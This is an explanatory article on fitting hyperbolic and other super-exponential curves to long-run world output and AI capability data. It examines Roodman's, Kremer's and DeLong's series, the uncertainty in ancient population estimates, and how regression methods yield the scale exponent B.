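# Fitting super-exponential trends to long-run economic and AI capability data

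## What makes growth super-exponential

Growth is super-exponential when its rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. World economic output has followed this pattern over the long run. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong to list its doublings since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, the next 600, and then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years. Researchers have fitted curves to records like this one since 1960, and more recently have fitted the same kinds of curve to measures of AI capability.

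The growth rate, g, is the proportional increase per unit of time. An economy that goes from 100 to 103 in a year has a growth rate of about 3%. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by g, or 23 years at 3% and 69 years at 1%. Growth is exponential when g stays constant, whether g is high or low. A savings account at a fixed 1% grows exponentially, and so does an epidemic whose cases double every week.

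A logarithmic scale makes the difference visible. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If y is the quantity and y₀ its starting value, exponential growth means

ln y = ln y₀ + g·t

which is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Super-exponential growth has a rising slope, so it bends upward. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew world output since 10,000 BCE this way with the best straight line through it, and the line misses badly.

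### Growth that depends on size

The standard formula for this kind of growth ties the growth rate to the size of the thing that is growing:

g = s·y^B

The growth rate of y is s·y^B, where s is a constant that depends on the units and B is the scale exponent. Doubling y multiplies this rate by 2^B. If B is zero, the rate is the same at every size and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises as y gets larger.

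*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) traces the formula to a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, best known for its tongue-in-cheek "doomsday" of infinite population on 13 November 2026. They reasoned that if two separate populations each grow at 2%, the two together also grow at 2%, so exponential growth requires that members not interact. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up, and the number of possible interactions depends on how many people there are.

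Roodman's essay illustrates the second effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input, taking each from 2 to 6. Because the inputs have tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation.

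The formula has an exact solution, and there is a short way to see it. Under g = s·y^B, the quantity y^(−B) falls by the same amount, s·B, in every unit of time. Anything that falls at a steady pace reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date t_c, the singularity date. When y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. Rearranging gives

y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

and putting this back into the growth equation gives a rule that needs neither s nor y:

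t_c − t = 1/(B·g)

The time left until t_c is 1/(B·g), where B is the scale exponent and g is the current growth rate. The doubling time, (ln 2)/g, is therefore (ln 2)·B·(t_c − t), which falls linearly with time and reaches zero at t_c.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates from DeLong's figures that when the world economy doubles, its absolute yearly increase grows by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. Under exponential growth, the factor would be exactly 2. The absolute increase is s·y^(1+B), so B lies between 0.5 and 0.75. AI Impacts puts the divergence about 200 years after growth reaches 1% a year. This matches the rule at B = 0.5, since 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200. At B = 0.75, the rule gives about 133 years.

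The table starts three economies at a growth rate of 1% a year and follows them through five doublings.

| | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling (years) | 69.3 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Second doubling | 69.3 | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Third doubling | 69.3 | 29.3 | 12.5 |
| Fourth doubling | 69.3 | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| Fifth doubling | 69.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| All five together | 346.6 | 164.6 | 96.9 |
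| Growth rate afterwards | 1% | 5.7% | 32% |
| Years left until t_c | no such date | 35.4 | 3.1 |

Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before: 0.71 times for B = 0.5, half for B = 1. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, in the way that 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on never passes 100. (The first doubling already takes less than 69.3 years when B is above zero, because growth speeds up while it is under way.)

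The same ratio gives a crude estimate of B from Christiano's list. The doublings shrink from 1,000 years to 15 in seven steps, an average factor of 0.55 per step, which corresponds to a B of about 0.87. Adding just one more entry to the end of this two-thousand-year record, the 20-year doubling that ended in 1995, lowers B to about 0.71.

Two curves that fit the past equally well can differ without limit in their forecasts for the next few decades. Suppose an economy follows a hyperbolic path with B = 0.5 and is now growing at 3% a year. An exponential drawn through its level today and its level ten years ago stays within about half a percent of the true path during that decade, well within the error of most economic statistics. Thirty years from now, the exponential puts output at 2.3 times today's level and the hyperbola puts it at 3.3 times. After sixty years, the multiples are 5.3 and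 100, and less than seven years later the hyperbola reaches infinity. The economist Robert Solow, whom Roodman quotes, similarly distinguished a quantity that eventually passes any bound from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Nobody expects output to become infinite, but planning the next half-century around a fivefold rise is very different from planning it around a hundredfold one.

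### Other curves that bend

An upward bend on a logarithmic scale does not establish that the curve is a hyperbola. The double exponential, for one, accelerates forever and never reaches infinity. Its growth rate itself grows exponentially:

y = e^(a·e^(c·t))

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) calls this kind of path a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. In the paper's examples, a small change in assumptions separates the two. If machines take over every task in producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate of output rises exponentially, which is Type I. If machines also take over every task in producing new ideas, the result is Type II. A simplified version of this second case is the growth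 equation with s set to 1, and the paper's singularity date for that version is the 1/(B·g) rule in different notation.

Under the growth equation, each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, whereas in a double exponential each doubling adds only a fixed amount to the rate. Roodman finds this weaker feedback in the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology, where growth can speed up indefinitely but there is no singularity.

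The quadratic in logs is gentler still:

ln y = a + b·t + c·t²

A log-quadratic trend has a growth rate of b + 2c·t, so the rate rises by the same number of percentage points every year. The rate depends only on the date, not on the size of what is growing, so the formula is convenient for describing a bend in the trend but explains it poorly.

The name of a curve can mislead because it depends on the scale used for fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate curves, including a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, to measures of AI progress. One measure is the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI fits the curves to the logarithm of this time horizon, so its "linear" curve is an ordinary exponential in the time horizon itself, and its "exponential"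 is a double exponential. In its "hyperbolic" curve, the logarithm goes to infinity like 1/(t_c − t), which is far steeper near t_c than anything the growth equation produces.

In a chain of exponentials, growth accelerates only at trend breaks, where it shifts from one steady rate to a higher one. On a logarithmic scale, this looks like a series of straight segments joined at corners. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, list one such permanent increase in the growth rate among the possible effects of AI. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to a little over 2% a year.

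Growth can also move smoothly from one exponential to the next. The economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, all present from the start, with the faster ones beginning so small that they took a long time to noticeably affect the total. The sum's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their size, so it rises as the faster parts make up more of the total. This makes growth super-exponential throughout, but its rate can never exceed that of the fastest part. Roodman points out that this limit disappears if ever-faster parts keep arriving, since an endless series of them would also end in a singularity.

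The S-curve has a ceiling on the quantity itself. In its most common form, the logistic, growth runs at

g = k·(1 − y/L)

where L is the ceiling. The rate is close to k while y is small, half of k at the midpoint, and near zero at the top. On a logarithmic scale this curve starts straight and then flattens, so its early stretch is very hard to tell from an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and placed the midpoint in June 2025. They also say that the data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

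A combination of logistic curves can bend upward on a logarithmic scale, although a single one never does. Ge et al. propose a model in which AI capability is a base term multiplied by one plus a reasoning term, with each term following its own S-curve. When the reasoning term takes off, it can raise the overall growth rate for a time. Both terms still approach a ceiling, so a period of super-exponential growth is compatible with a later plateau.

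### What a regression can tell

A regression finds the line or curve that passes closest to a set of points. The usual method, least squares, picks the line or curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which are the vertical gaps between it and the points. To fit an exponential, a researcher regresses ln y on time, and the slope is the growth rate.

Taking logarithms also changes how much each point affects the fit. A residual in logs is a proportional error, so missing by 10% counts the same for a small early value as for a large late one. On the original scale, the large late values dominate. Ge and colleagues warn against directly comparing the errors of their S-curve with those of METR's exponential, because they fitted the S-curve to the time horizons themselves, while METR fitted the exponential to their logarithms.

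Residuals can also show that a curve has the wrong shape. If growth is super-exponential, a straight line fitted to the logs will run too low at both ends of the record and too high in the middle. Kirchner (1996), in a set of teaching notes titled *Data Analysis Toolkit #10*, treats curved residuals as the sign that the relationship is not a straight line. He is more critical of r², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for. Adding another parameter always raises r², so a quadratic in logs will have a higher r² than a straight line even when the extra bend only follows noise. OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, shows how little a high r² can mean with a regression of Australian air passengers on rice production in Guinea, which has an r² of 0.958.

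The standard error of an estimate measures how far the estimate would typically move if the random errors had been different. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A common rule of thumb takes two standard errors on either side, which gives a range from 0.45 to 0.65, well above zero. That range covers only the kind of error the model allows for, not the chance that the formula is wrong. Forecasts have the same limitation. Kirchner shows that the uncertainty around a fitted line widens with distance from the middle of the data, and even that widening band assumes the line stays straight beyond the data.

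Ordinary standard errors also assume that the residuals are independent, but in data collected over time they are often serially correlated. The error at one date predicts the error at the next, so a high year tends to follow a high year. Neighbouring observations then partly repeat each other, and a hundred data points may carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones. *Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (Kirchner, 1996) reports that when the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.6 or more, the true standard error of a slope is over twice what a conventional regression gives. At a correlation of 0.5, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of about 30%, and a larger sample makes this worse.

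Serial correlation can also make data with no trend appear to bend. Kirchner plots an artificial series of trendless noise with a correlation of 0.9, and the points appear to decline for a while and then climb. Populations and economies are prone to this because shocks to them last. One extra birth, in his example, stays in the population count for a lifetime, and a plague that halves a workforce lowers output for generations.

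## Building a series of world output, and how uncertain it is

Gross world product (GWP) is the world's total economic output in a year, adjusted for prices. Nobody measured it in 1500 or 10,000 BCE, so researchers multiply estimates of population by estimates of output per person. Roodman built the series behind his B of 0.55 this way, and much of his source data was guesswork.

### Population

For 1500 onwards, Roodman takes population from Angus Maddison, an economist who spent much of his life estimating historical output. For 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, he uses Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. For earlier dates, he uses a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey, who put the human population at 125,000 in 1,000,000 BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE.

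Deevey multiplied the area that humans inhabited by an assumed population density. For 300,000 BCE, he used 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about 1 million people. Later attempts have not clearly done better. Hanson (1998) switched to more recent estimates of prehistoric population in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Roodman checked one that Hanson favoured, a 1984 figure of half a million people, and went back to Deevey after finding that its own inputs (34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people per square kilometre) give about 9.7 million.

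There is a little more evidence from 10,000 BCE on. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, as Roodman points out in an essay for Open Philanthropy, and scholars have studied how many people a given kind of farming can support. But most of the world had no census. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviewed six population datasets and found that all rest on educated guesswork. The best guesswork adds up regional estimates from specialists. Newberry's example of the worst is McEvedy and Jones's figure for the time before 10,000 BCE, which they based partly on the density of present-day gorilla populations.

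### Income per person

Maddison estimated world income per person for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE, and at shorter intervals after that. He measured it in 1990 international dollars, which correct for price differences between countries. Roodman uses these figures with later revisions for Western Europe. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes $400 per person a year, Maddison's estimate of subsistence income.

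To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumes that the logarithm of income per person rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. For example, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in 1 CE. By 1000 BCE it had reached 50 million, which is 68% of the way on a logarithmic scale. Income per person rose from $400 to $467 over the same period, and 68% of the way between those, also on a logarithmic scale, is $444. Multiplying $444 by 50 million people gives a GWP of $22.2 billion for 1000 BCE.

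| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 $) | GWP (billions of 1990 $) | Source of the income figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.60 | Assumed subsistence |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.02 | Interpolation |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22.2 | Interpolation |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | Maddison |
| 1000 CE | 265 | 453 | 120 | Maddison |
| 1300 CE | 360 | 551 | 198 | Interpolation |
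| 1500 CE | 438 | 625 | 274 | Maddison, revised |
| 1820 CE | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | Maddison |
| 1950 CE | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | Maddison |
| 2019 CE | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | Maddison, extended with IMF growth rates |

Roodman's full table has 21 dates from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE. Only two of them, 1 and 1000 CE, have a figure for income per person from Maddison. Roodman assumed the figure for one other date and interpolated the remaining 18. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rises 42-fold and income per person only 17%, so the growth in GWP over this period almost entirely reflects population growth. Any error in the population estimates causes a proportional error in GWP.

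As Roodman points out, his interpolation gives the wrong answer when population and income move in opposite directions. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in his series average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell.

### De Long's series

De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) contains the first GWP series to cover a million years. Its population figures come from the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 paper tested a theory of population and technology against equally long records. Kremer relied on Deevey and on McEvedy and Jones, so De Long and Roodman start from nearly the same population figures but differ on income.

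De Long noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when its income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. This fits Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows when people produce more than they need to subsist. De Long used the relationship to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. When growth is close to zero, his method gives an income of about $340 per person. For 1 CE he puts population growth at about 0.055% a year, which adds $64 and brings income to $404.

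De Long then adjusted for new kinds of goods. Maddison valued past output at recent prices, without accounting for goods such as telephones that nobody in 1800 could buy at any price. De Long judged that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, which implies that the range of goods has quadrupled. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of goods available, so he multiplied the growth in output since 1800 by four, a choice he calls "somewhat arbitrary". This raises the estimated increase in world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold, and average growth over that period from 2.0% to 2.7% a year. The growth rates before 1800 do not change, so the adjustment by itself makes the record look more super-exponential. De Long also published a series without the adjustment, which he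 called "ex-Nordhaus" after William Nordhaus, the economist whose argument had prompted it.

Roodman uses neither step. He sees no reason to start counting new goods in 1800, since the quality and variety of products also improved in many places between 800 and 1800. He cannot put a number on those gains, so he leaves all such adjustments out. He objects to the income step because De Long measured the relationship between income and population growth while the world was escaping Malthusian limits, then applied it to millennia when those limits held. He also faults De Long for pairing income in 1800 with population growth over the next 50 years but income in 1960 with growth over the next five, and for including some interpolated points in the regression.

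Maddison later published his own estimates for the centuries before 1820, and De Long's method had not predicted them well. Maddison's income per person falls from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 in 1500. De Long's rises from $404 to $494 and then to $512 over the same periods. Maddison's ancient incomes are also estimates, so this comparison doesn't test De Long's method against measurements. For 1300, Roodman and De Long both put world population at 360 million. Roodman puts income per person at $551 and De Long's ex-Nordhaus series puts it at $331, so the choice of method alone makes Roodman's world output two-thirds higher.

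Newberry prefers the ex-Nordhaus series to the Maddison Project, the group at the University of Groningen that continues Maddison's work. The project's estimates begin in 1 CE, and its regional figures do not add up cleanly to a world total. The long-run GDP series at Our World in Data, last updated in July 2026, also begins in 1 CE. For anything earlier, researchers still depend on reconstructions like De Long's and Roodman's. (Roodman's estimate of B moves only modestly when he swaps one for the other.)

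### Error ranges and weights

Roodman takes his error ranges from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use that climate modellers use. The ranges run from ±100% in 10,000 BCE to ±1% in 2000, with straight-line interpolation between the stated dates. He writes the range as a fraction, h, and gives each observation in his regression a weight of

1/(1 + 2h²)

An observation with no error would have a weight of 1.

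| Year | Error range | h | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 1700 CE | ±25% | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 1900 CE | ±5% | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 2000 CE | ±1% | 0.01 | 0.9998 |

The 2 is there because the regression uses the change from one date to the next, and both dates contribute an error. This assumes the two errors are independent.

The weights give the ancient data a fairly large influence. A guess about 10,000 BCE counts a third as much as a figure for 2000 based on modern censuses. HYDE gives no confidence level for its ranges, and ±100% cannot be taken literally, since its lower end is a population of zero. If the ancient figures are all too high or all too low, giving them less weight reduces the resulting bias but does not remove it.

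### A factor of 1.5 in the year 1

In the published figures, population grows faster after 1 CE than it did on average over the previous ten thousand years, which looks like acceleration. In the discussion under Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano points out that this difference is sensitive to an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE. The error range for that date is wider than this factor. The table below applies the factor in both directions to Roodman's figure of 168 million and leaves the figures for all other dates unchanged.

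| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 1 to 1500 CE | 1000 BCE to 1 CE | 1 to 1000 CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 million | 0.033% | 0.091% | 0.081% | 0.086% |
| 168 million | 0.037% | 0.064% | 0.121% | 0.046% |
| 252 million | 0.041% | 0.037% | 0.162% | 0.005% |

If 168 million people were alive in 1 CE, the population grew 1.7 times as fast over the next 1,500 years as over the previous 10,000. With 112 million it grew 2.7 times as fast, and with 252 million slightly slower than before. Changing the estimate for 1 CE by a factor of 1.5 changes its logarithm by 0.405, which shifts the annual growth rate by only 0.004 percentage points over the earlier period but by 0.027 over the later one. The two rates also move in opposite directions, because an estimate that is too high raises growth before 1 CE and lowers it afterwards.

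The choice of period also matters. If we compare single millennia, growth in the published figures slows after 1 CE, from 0.121% to 0.046%.

Errors of this size are too small to hide the acceleration over the whole record. GWP grew at an average of 2.3% a year between 1820 and 2019. If it had also grown at that rate before 1820, it would have been at its 10,000 BCE level in about 1550. A tenfold error in the 10,000 BCE figure would move that date by only a century. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history than it is now. It is uncertain whether growth was already speeding up between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

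### Tracing the numbers to their sources

Garfinkel examined several datasets to see how much evidence supported the claim that growth had been accelerating since the start of farming. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that most of the premodern growth data is extremely unreliable, and he thinks a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

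His finding also applies to Roodman's table, which has the same populations as Kremer's series at the dates they share in that period, from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 100 million in 500 BCE. These shared figures make up seven of the table's eight rows between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. A regression counts them as seven observations, although they may all come from one author's sketch.

Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the authors copied each other. De Long noted how close the estimates were but added that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct". Newberry says that McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on work from decades earlier, and that Kremer, Maddison and HYDE then all drew on McEvedy and Jones. In *Historical Population Estimates*, Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002) trace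 even the consensus on growth since 1650 to one person, Walter Willcox, who was keen to present seventeenth-century population growth as evidence of the worldwide effect of European expansion.

Scholars who work directly from the ancient evidence disagree much more. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) reports that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though some of his census figures survive. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty.

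ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a blog series on ancient history, calls books like the *Atlas* "mostly built on sand". The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued in the *Journal of Economic History* that, for much of the world before modern censuses, nobody knows the figures it supplies. He directs much of his criticism at the economists who treat the numbers as data, since McEvedy and Jones were open about their methods and admitted, half-jokingly, that they occasionally pulled figures out of the sky.

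Better population figures are possible for recent centuries than for the ancient world, which has far fewer sources. Federico and Tena-Junguito's *World population 1800-1938* re-estimates the population of every polity over that period from first-hand sources and country studies. They made these estimates because no continuous series of world population covered the years before the First World War, and arguably none covered the years before 1950.

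### Circular estimates

Random errors blur a trend, but an estimate can also have a trend built into it by assumption. If an author fills a gap by assuming how populations grow, a regression on the filled-in series will recover that assumption. The *Atlas* often inferred population from what its authors believed about a country's economy. Economists have then used those populations to study economic growth, in which case, as Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation, "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption".

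Deevey, for example, based his figures on the assumptions that the area humans occupied had grown steadily for a million years and that density within it had grown too. He later called his treatment "not very professional". Birchenall (2007) points out in *Population and Technology* that these two assumptions together produce rising growth rates "by construction". The second assumption is doubtful, since evidence from recent hunter-gatherers suggests that people who spread from the tropics into temperate regions lived at lower densities.

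McEvedy and Jones did something similar for 1 CE, the date that matters most in the table above. They set its population about 100 million below that of 1000 CE, and defended the choice partly by saying it suited the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". In Roodman's figures, the ratio between those two dates is 1.58. If they had assumed no growth over the first millennium, the apparent acceleration after 1 CE would have vanished.

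Other authors were just as open. Jean-Noël Biraben, who compiled another of the datasets that Newberry reviewed, wrote that "we drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". The demographer John Durand graded the estimates of a third compiler, Colin Clark, from A to D. He gave most a D, meaning that they rested on assumed growth rates rather than data about the place or period.

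Circularity can also hide acceleration, because an author who fills a long gap at a constant growth rate removes any acceleration inside it. Filling gaps also exaggerates how much anyone knows. If two genuine estimates lie a thousand years apart and someone fills in the nine centuries between them at a constant rate, a regression has ten identical growth rates instead of one, and its standard error will be much too small. For this reason Roodman takes only the error ranges from HYDE and not its populations, which HYDE's compilers interpolated to even intervals. Newberry, who wanted the best available population figures and was not fitting a growth equation, prefers HYDE's for 5000 BCE onwards.

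### Radiocarbon dates

Radiocarbon dating can be used to estimate past populations without relying on the old books. Archaeologists date organic remains such as charcoal and bone and count how many fall in each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. Garfinkel looked at several of these regional series, which he believed economists had not analysed before. Many show isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and the archaeologists who compiled them typically link each burst to the start of intensive farming in that region. Garfinkel judged that his best-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

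The method has its own errors. Some kinds of deposit disappear over time, as Newberry notes, so without a correction even a constant population would appear to grow towards the present. The amount people leave behind also depends on how they live, which is Christiano's main concern. He expected radiocarbon counts to be unreliable for tracking growth rates when people were changing how they lived and what they made. The bursts appear during one such period, the arrival of farming.

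Christiano was not persuaded by the shape of the curves either. Two exponentials joined together fit each regional series well, but the join falls at a different kind of event each time. He had simulated growth models with smooth acceleration and random shocks, and single runs of those models looked much like these curves. He also asked whether "intensive agriculture" was a well-defined event or just a label for the moment when the counts started to climb. Garfinkel replied that he was unsure. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are close to useless for telling a long acceleration from a one-time change, and that the other premodern datasets probably are.

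## Estimating how growth depends on size: three regression methods

To estimate the scale exponent B in g = s·y^B from a series of world output, researchers fit a hyperbola to output itself, regress growth rates on output, or fit a model in which random shocks change later growth. The three methods give similar values of B for world output, but they treat error very differently, so their standard errors are not equally believable.

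### Fitting the curve to levels

The oldest method uses the solution of the growth equation. Taking logarithms of y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B) gives

ln y = A − (1/B)·ln(t_c − t)

where A collects the constants. Once t_c has a value, this is a straight line in ln(t_c − t) with a slope of −1/B. The procedure is to pick a singularity date, count how many years before it each observation falls, regress ln y on the logarithm of that number, and read B off the slope. Then pick another date and repeat. Roodman thinks von Foerster and his colleagues probably did this in 1960, choosing 13 November 2026 somewhat informally and fitting the rest by ordinary least squares.

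Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fixed t_c at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, because estimating it along with the other parameters gave many different solutions whose typical errors differed by a few percent at most. For world population, a later date improved the fit to recent centuries and worsened the fit to early ones. With t_c free, the best fit put it at 2078 with a B of about 0.53, but they described the uncertainty in the date as very large.

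The table below applies the procedure to seven of Roodman's GWP figures: those for 10,000 BCE, 1, 1000, 1500, 1820, 1950 and 2019.

| Assumed t_c | Estimated B | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.68 | 0.985 |
| 2047 | 0.60 | 0.981 |
| 2060 | 0.57 | 0.974 |
| 2100 | 0.51 | 0.953 |

A later singularity date goes with a smaller B. R² is little help in choosing between the rows, since moving the date by 70 years lowers it by only 0.03. It does distinguish these curves from an exponential, which has an R² of 0.62 on the same seven points.

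With t_c at 2047, the fit has an R² of 0.98, even though recorded output is about twice the fitted value in the year 1 and about half of it in 1820. R² compares the errors with the total variation, and output rises 46,000-fold over this record, so errors of a factor of two barely lower it. Neighbouring output levels also stay fairly close even when growth rates jump around, because each level builds on the last. Output in 1820, for example, is output in 1500 multiplied by the growth in between.

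This smoothness also makes the usual standard error too small. For t_c = 2047, the textbook formula gives B a standard error of 0.04. That formula assumes independent errors, but the seven errors here are serially correlated, since a plague or an unusually good century shifts every later level. The formula also treats t_c as known. Moving t_c from 2030 to 2060 changes B by 0.11, almost three times the standard error.

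Roodman drew this kind of plot for his essay, with years before 2047 on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The points lie close to a straight line, and he says the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples". The axes cause some of this shrinking. The vertical axis covers nearly five powers of ten, so a doubling takes up about a fifteenth of its height.

It can also be easy to miss that a plot of this kind uses a different formula. For world GDP, Johansen and Sornette took the logarithm of GDP twice, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. A straight line on their plot means that ln y grows like a power of 1/(t_c − t), so the line's slope does not give B. Epoch AI calls this much steeper curve hyperbolic.

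### The reciprocal plot

When B = 1 there is a simpler version that needs no guess at t_c. The solution becomes y = 1/(s·(t_c − t)), so

1/y = s·(t_c − t)

and the reciprocal of output falls along a straight line that reaches zero at t_c. Plot 1/y against the date, draw the line, and see where it meets the axis.

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, took the reciprocals of Maddison's world GDP figures. From 1000 to 1955 they lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 1972. From about 1955 they bend upward from the line, which means that growth was slower than hyperbolic. Nielsen concluded that there was never a takeoff and that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of world growth.

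The reciprocal plot cannot support such a strong conclusion, because it magnifies small values of y and squeezes large ones together. Nielsen notes the magnification himself, but the squeezing matters more for the Industrial Revolution. His fitted line puts world output in 1913 at about $1,980 billion, while Roodman's series, also built on Maddison, has $2,767 billion. Recorded output is 40% above the curve, but on the reciprocal plot that gap is less than 2% of the line's height in the year 1000. A nineteenth-century takeoff would be hard to see on this plot because every point from that period is close to zero.

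Nielsen also finds straight lines for separate regions, but they reach zero at very different dates, such as 1897 for the former Soviet Union, 1929 for Western Europe and 2040 for Asia. For Africa he needs two lines, one up to 1820 that reaches zero in 2473 and a steeper one after it that reaches zero in 1972. A sum of such hyperbolas is a hyperbola only if they all share one singularity date. So although the regional lines and the world line all look straight, they cannot all be exactly right.

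Fixing B at 1 is also a strong assumption. It moves the singularity to 1972, decades earlier than any date in the table above.

### Regressing the growth rate on the level

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used growth rates instead of levels. He expected B = 1 for population on theoretical grounds. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use each invention, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If population also rises to whatever level the technology can feed, its growth rate is proportional to its size. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the economic version of this claim, which Garfinkel calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis.

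For each pair of neighbouring dates, the regression uses the average yearly growth between them and the level at the earlier date. The next table lists these values for the same seven GWP figures as before, which give six growth rates.

| Period | Years | GWP at start (billion $) | GWP at end (billion $) | Growth per year | Growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 10,000 | 1.60 | 78.4 | 0.039% | 0.017% |
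| 1–1000 | 999 | 78.4 | 120 | 0.043% | 0.18% |
| 1000–1500 | 500 | 120 | 274 | 0.17% | 0.24% |
| 1500–1820 | 320 | 274 | 741 | 0.31% | 0.39% |
| 1820–1950 | 130 | 741 | 5,318 | 1.5% | 0.72% |
| 1950–2019 | 69 | 5,318 | 73,640 | 3.8% | 2.4% |

From 1820 to 1950, output rose from 741 to 5,318, a factor of 7.18. The natural logarithm of 7.18 is 1.97, and dividing by 130 years gives a growth rate g of 0.0152 a year. Since ln g = ln s + B·ln y, B is the slope of ln g against ln y. For this period, ln g is −4.19 and ln y, using output in 1820, is 6.61.

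The least-squares slope is one sum divided by another. For each of the six rows, we take the difference between ln y and its average, and between ln g and its average. The products of these two differences add up to 22.4, and the squares of the ln y differences add up to 36.7. The slope B is therefore 22.4/36.7, or about 0.61.

This B is almost the same as the one the levels method gives for t_c = 2047. But R² is 0.78 instead of 0.98, and the standard error is 0.16 instead of 0.04, even though both methods use the same seven numbers. Some errors are visible in growth rates but not in levels. For example, the fitted growth rate for the first millennium is four times the recorded one.

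Long gaps between observations cause some trouble even in this small example. Output rose 49-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. If B is 0.55, the growth rate should have risen more than eightfold within that single row, so the starting level is a poor match for the period's average growth rate. Using the level halfway between each period's starting and ending levels on a logarithmic scale raises B to 0.69, but that halfway level depends on the growth the regression is meant to explain.

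Kremer had 37 growth rates for world population between 1,000,000 BCE and 1990. He could not take their logarithms because his figures show no growth in some periods and a decline after the Black Death, so he regressed the rates themselves on population, starting with a straight line. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept was close to zero, as his theory predicted.

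He then allowed for the unequal gaps. If every year brings its own shock, an average over many years is steadier than an average over a few, and its variance should shrink in proportion to the length of the gap. Kremer therefore weighted each observation by the length of its gap, so a 1,000-year gap counts a hundred times as much as a ten-year one. The slope hardly changed, but R² fell from 0.92 to 0.62. (The six GWP rows, with the same weights and without logarithms or an intercept, give a B of about 0.75.)

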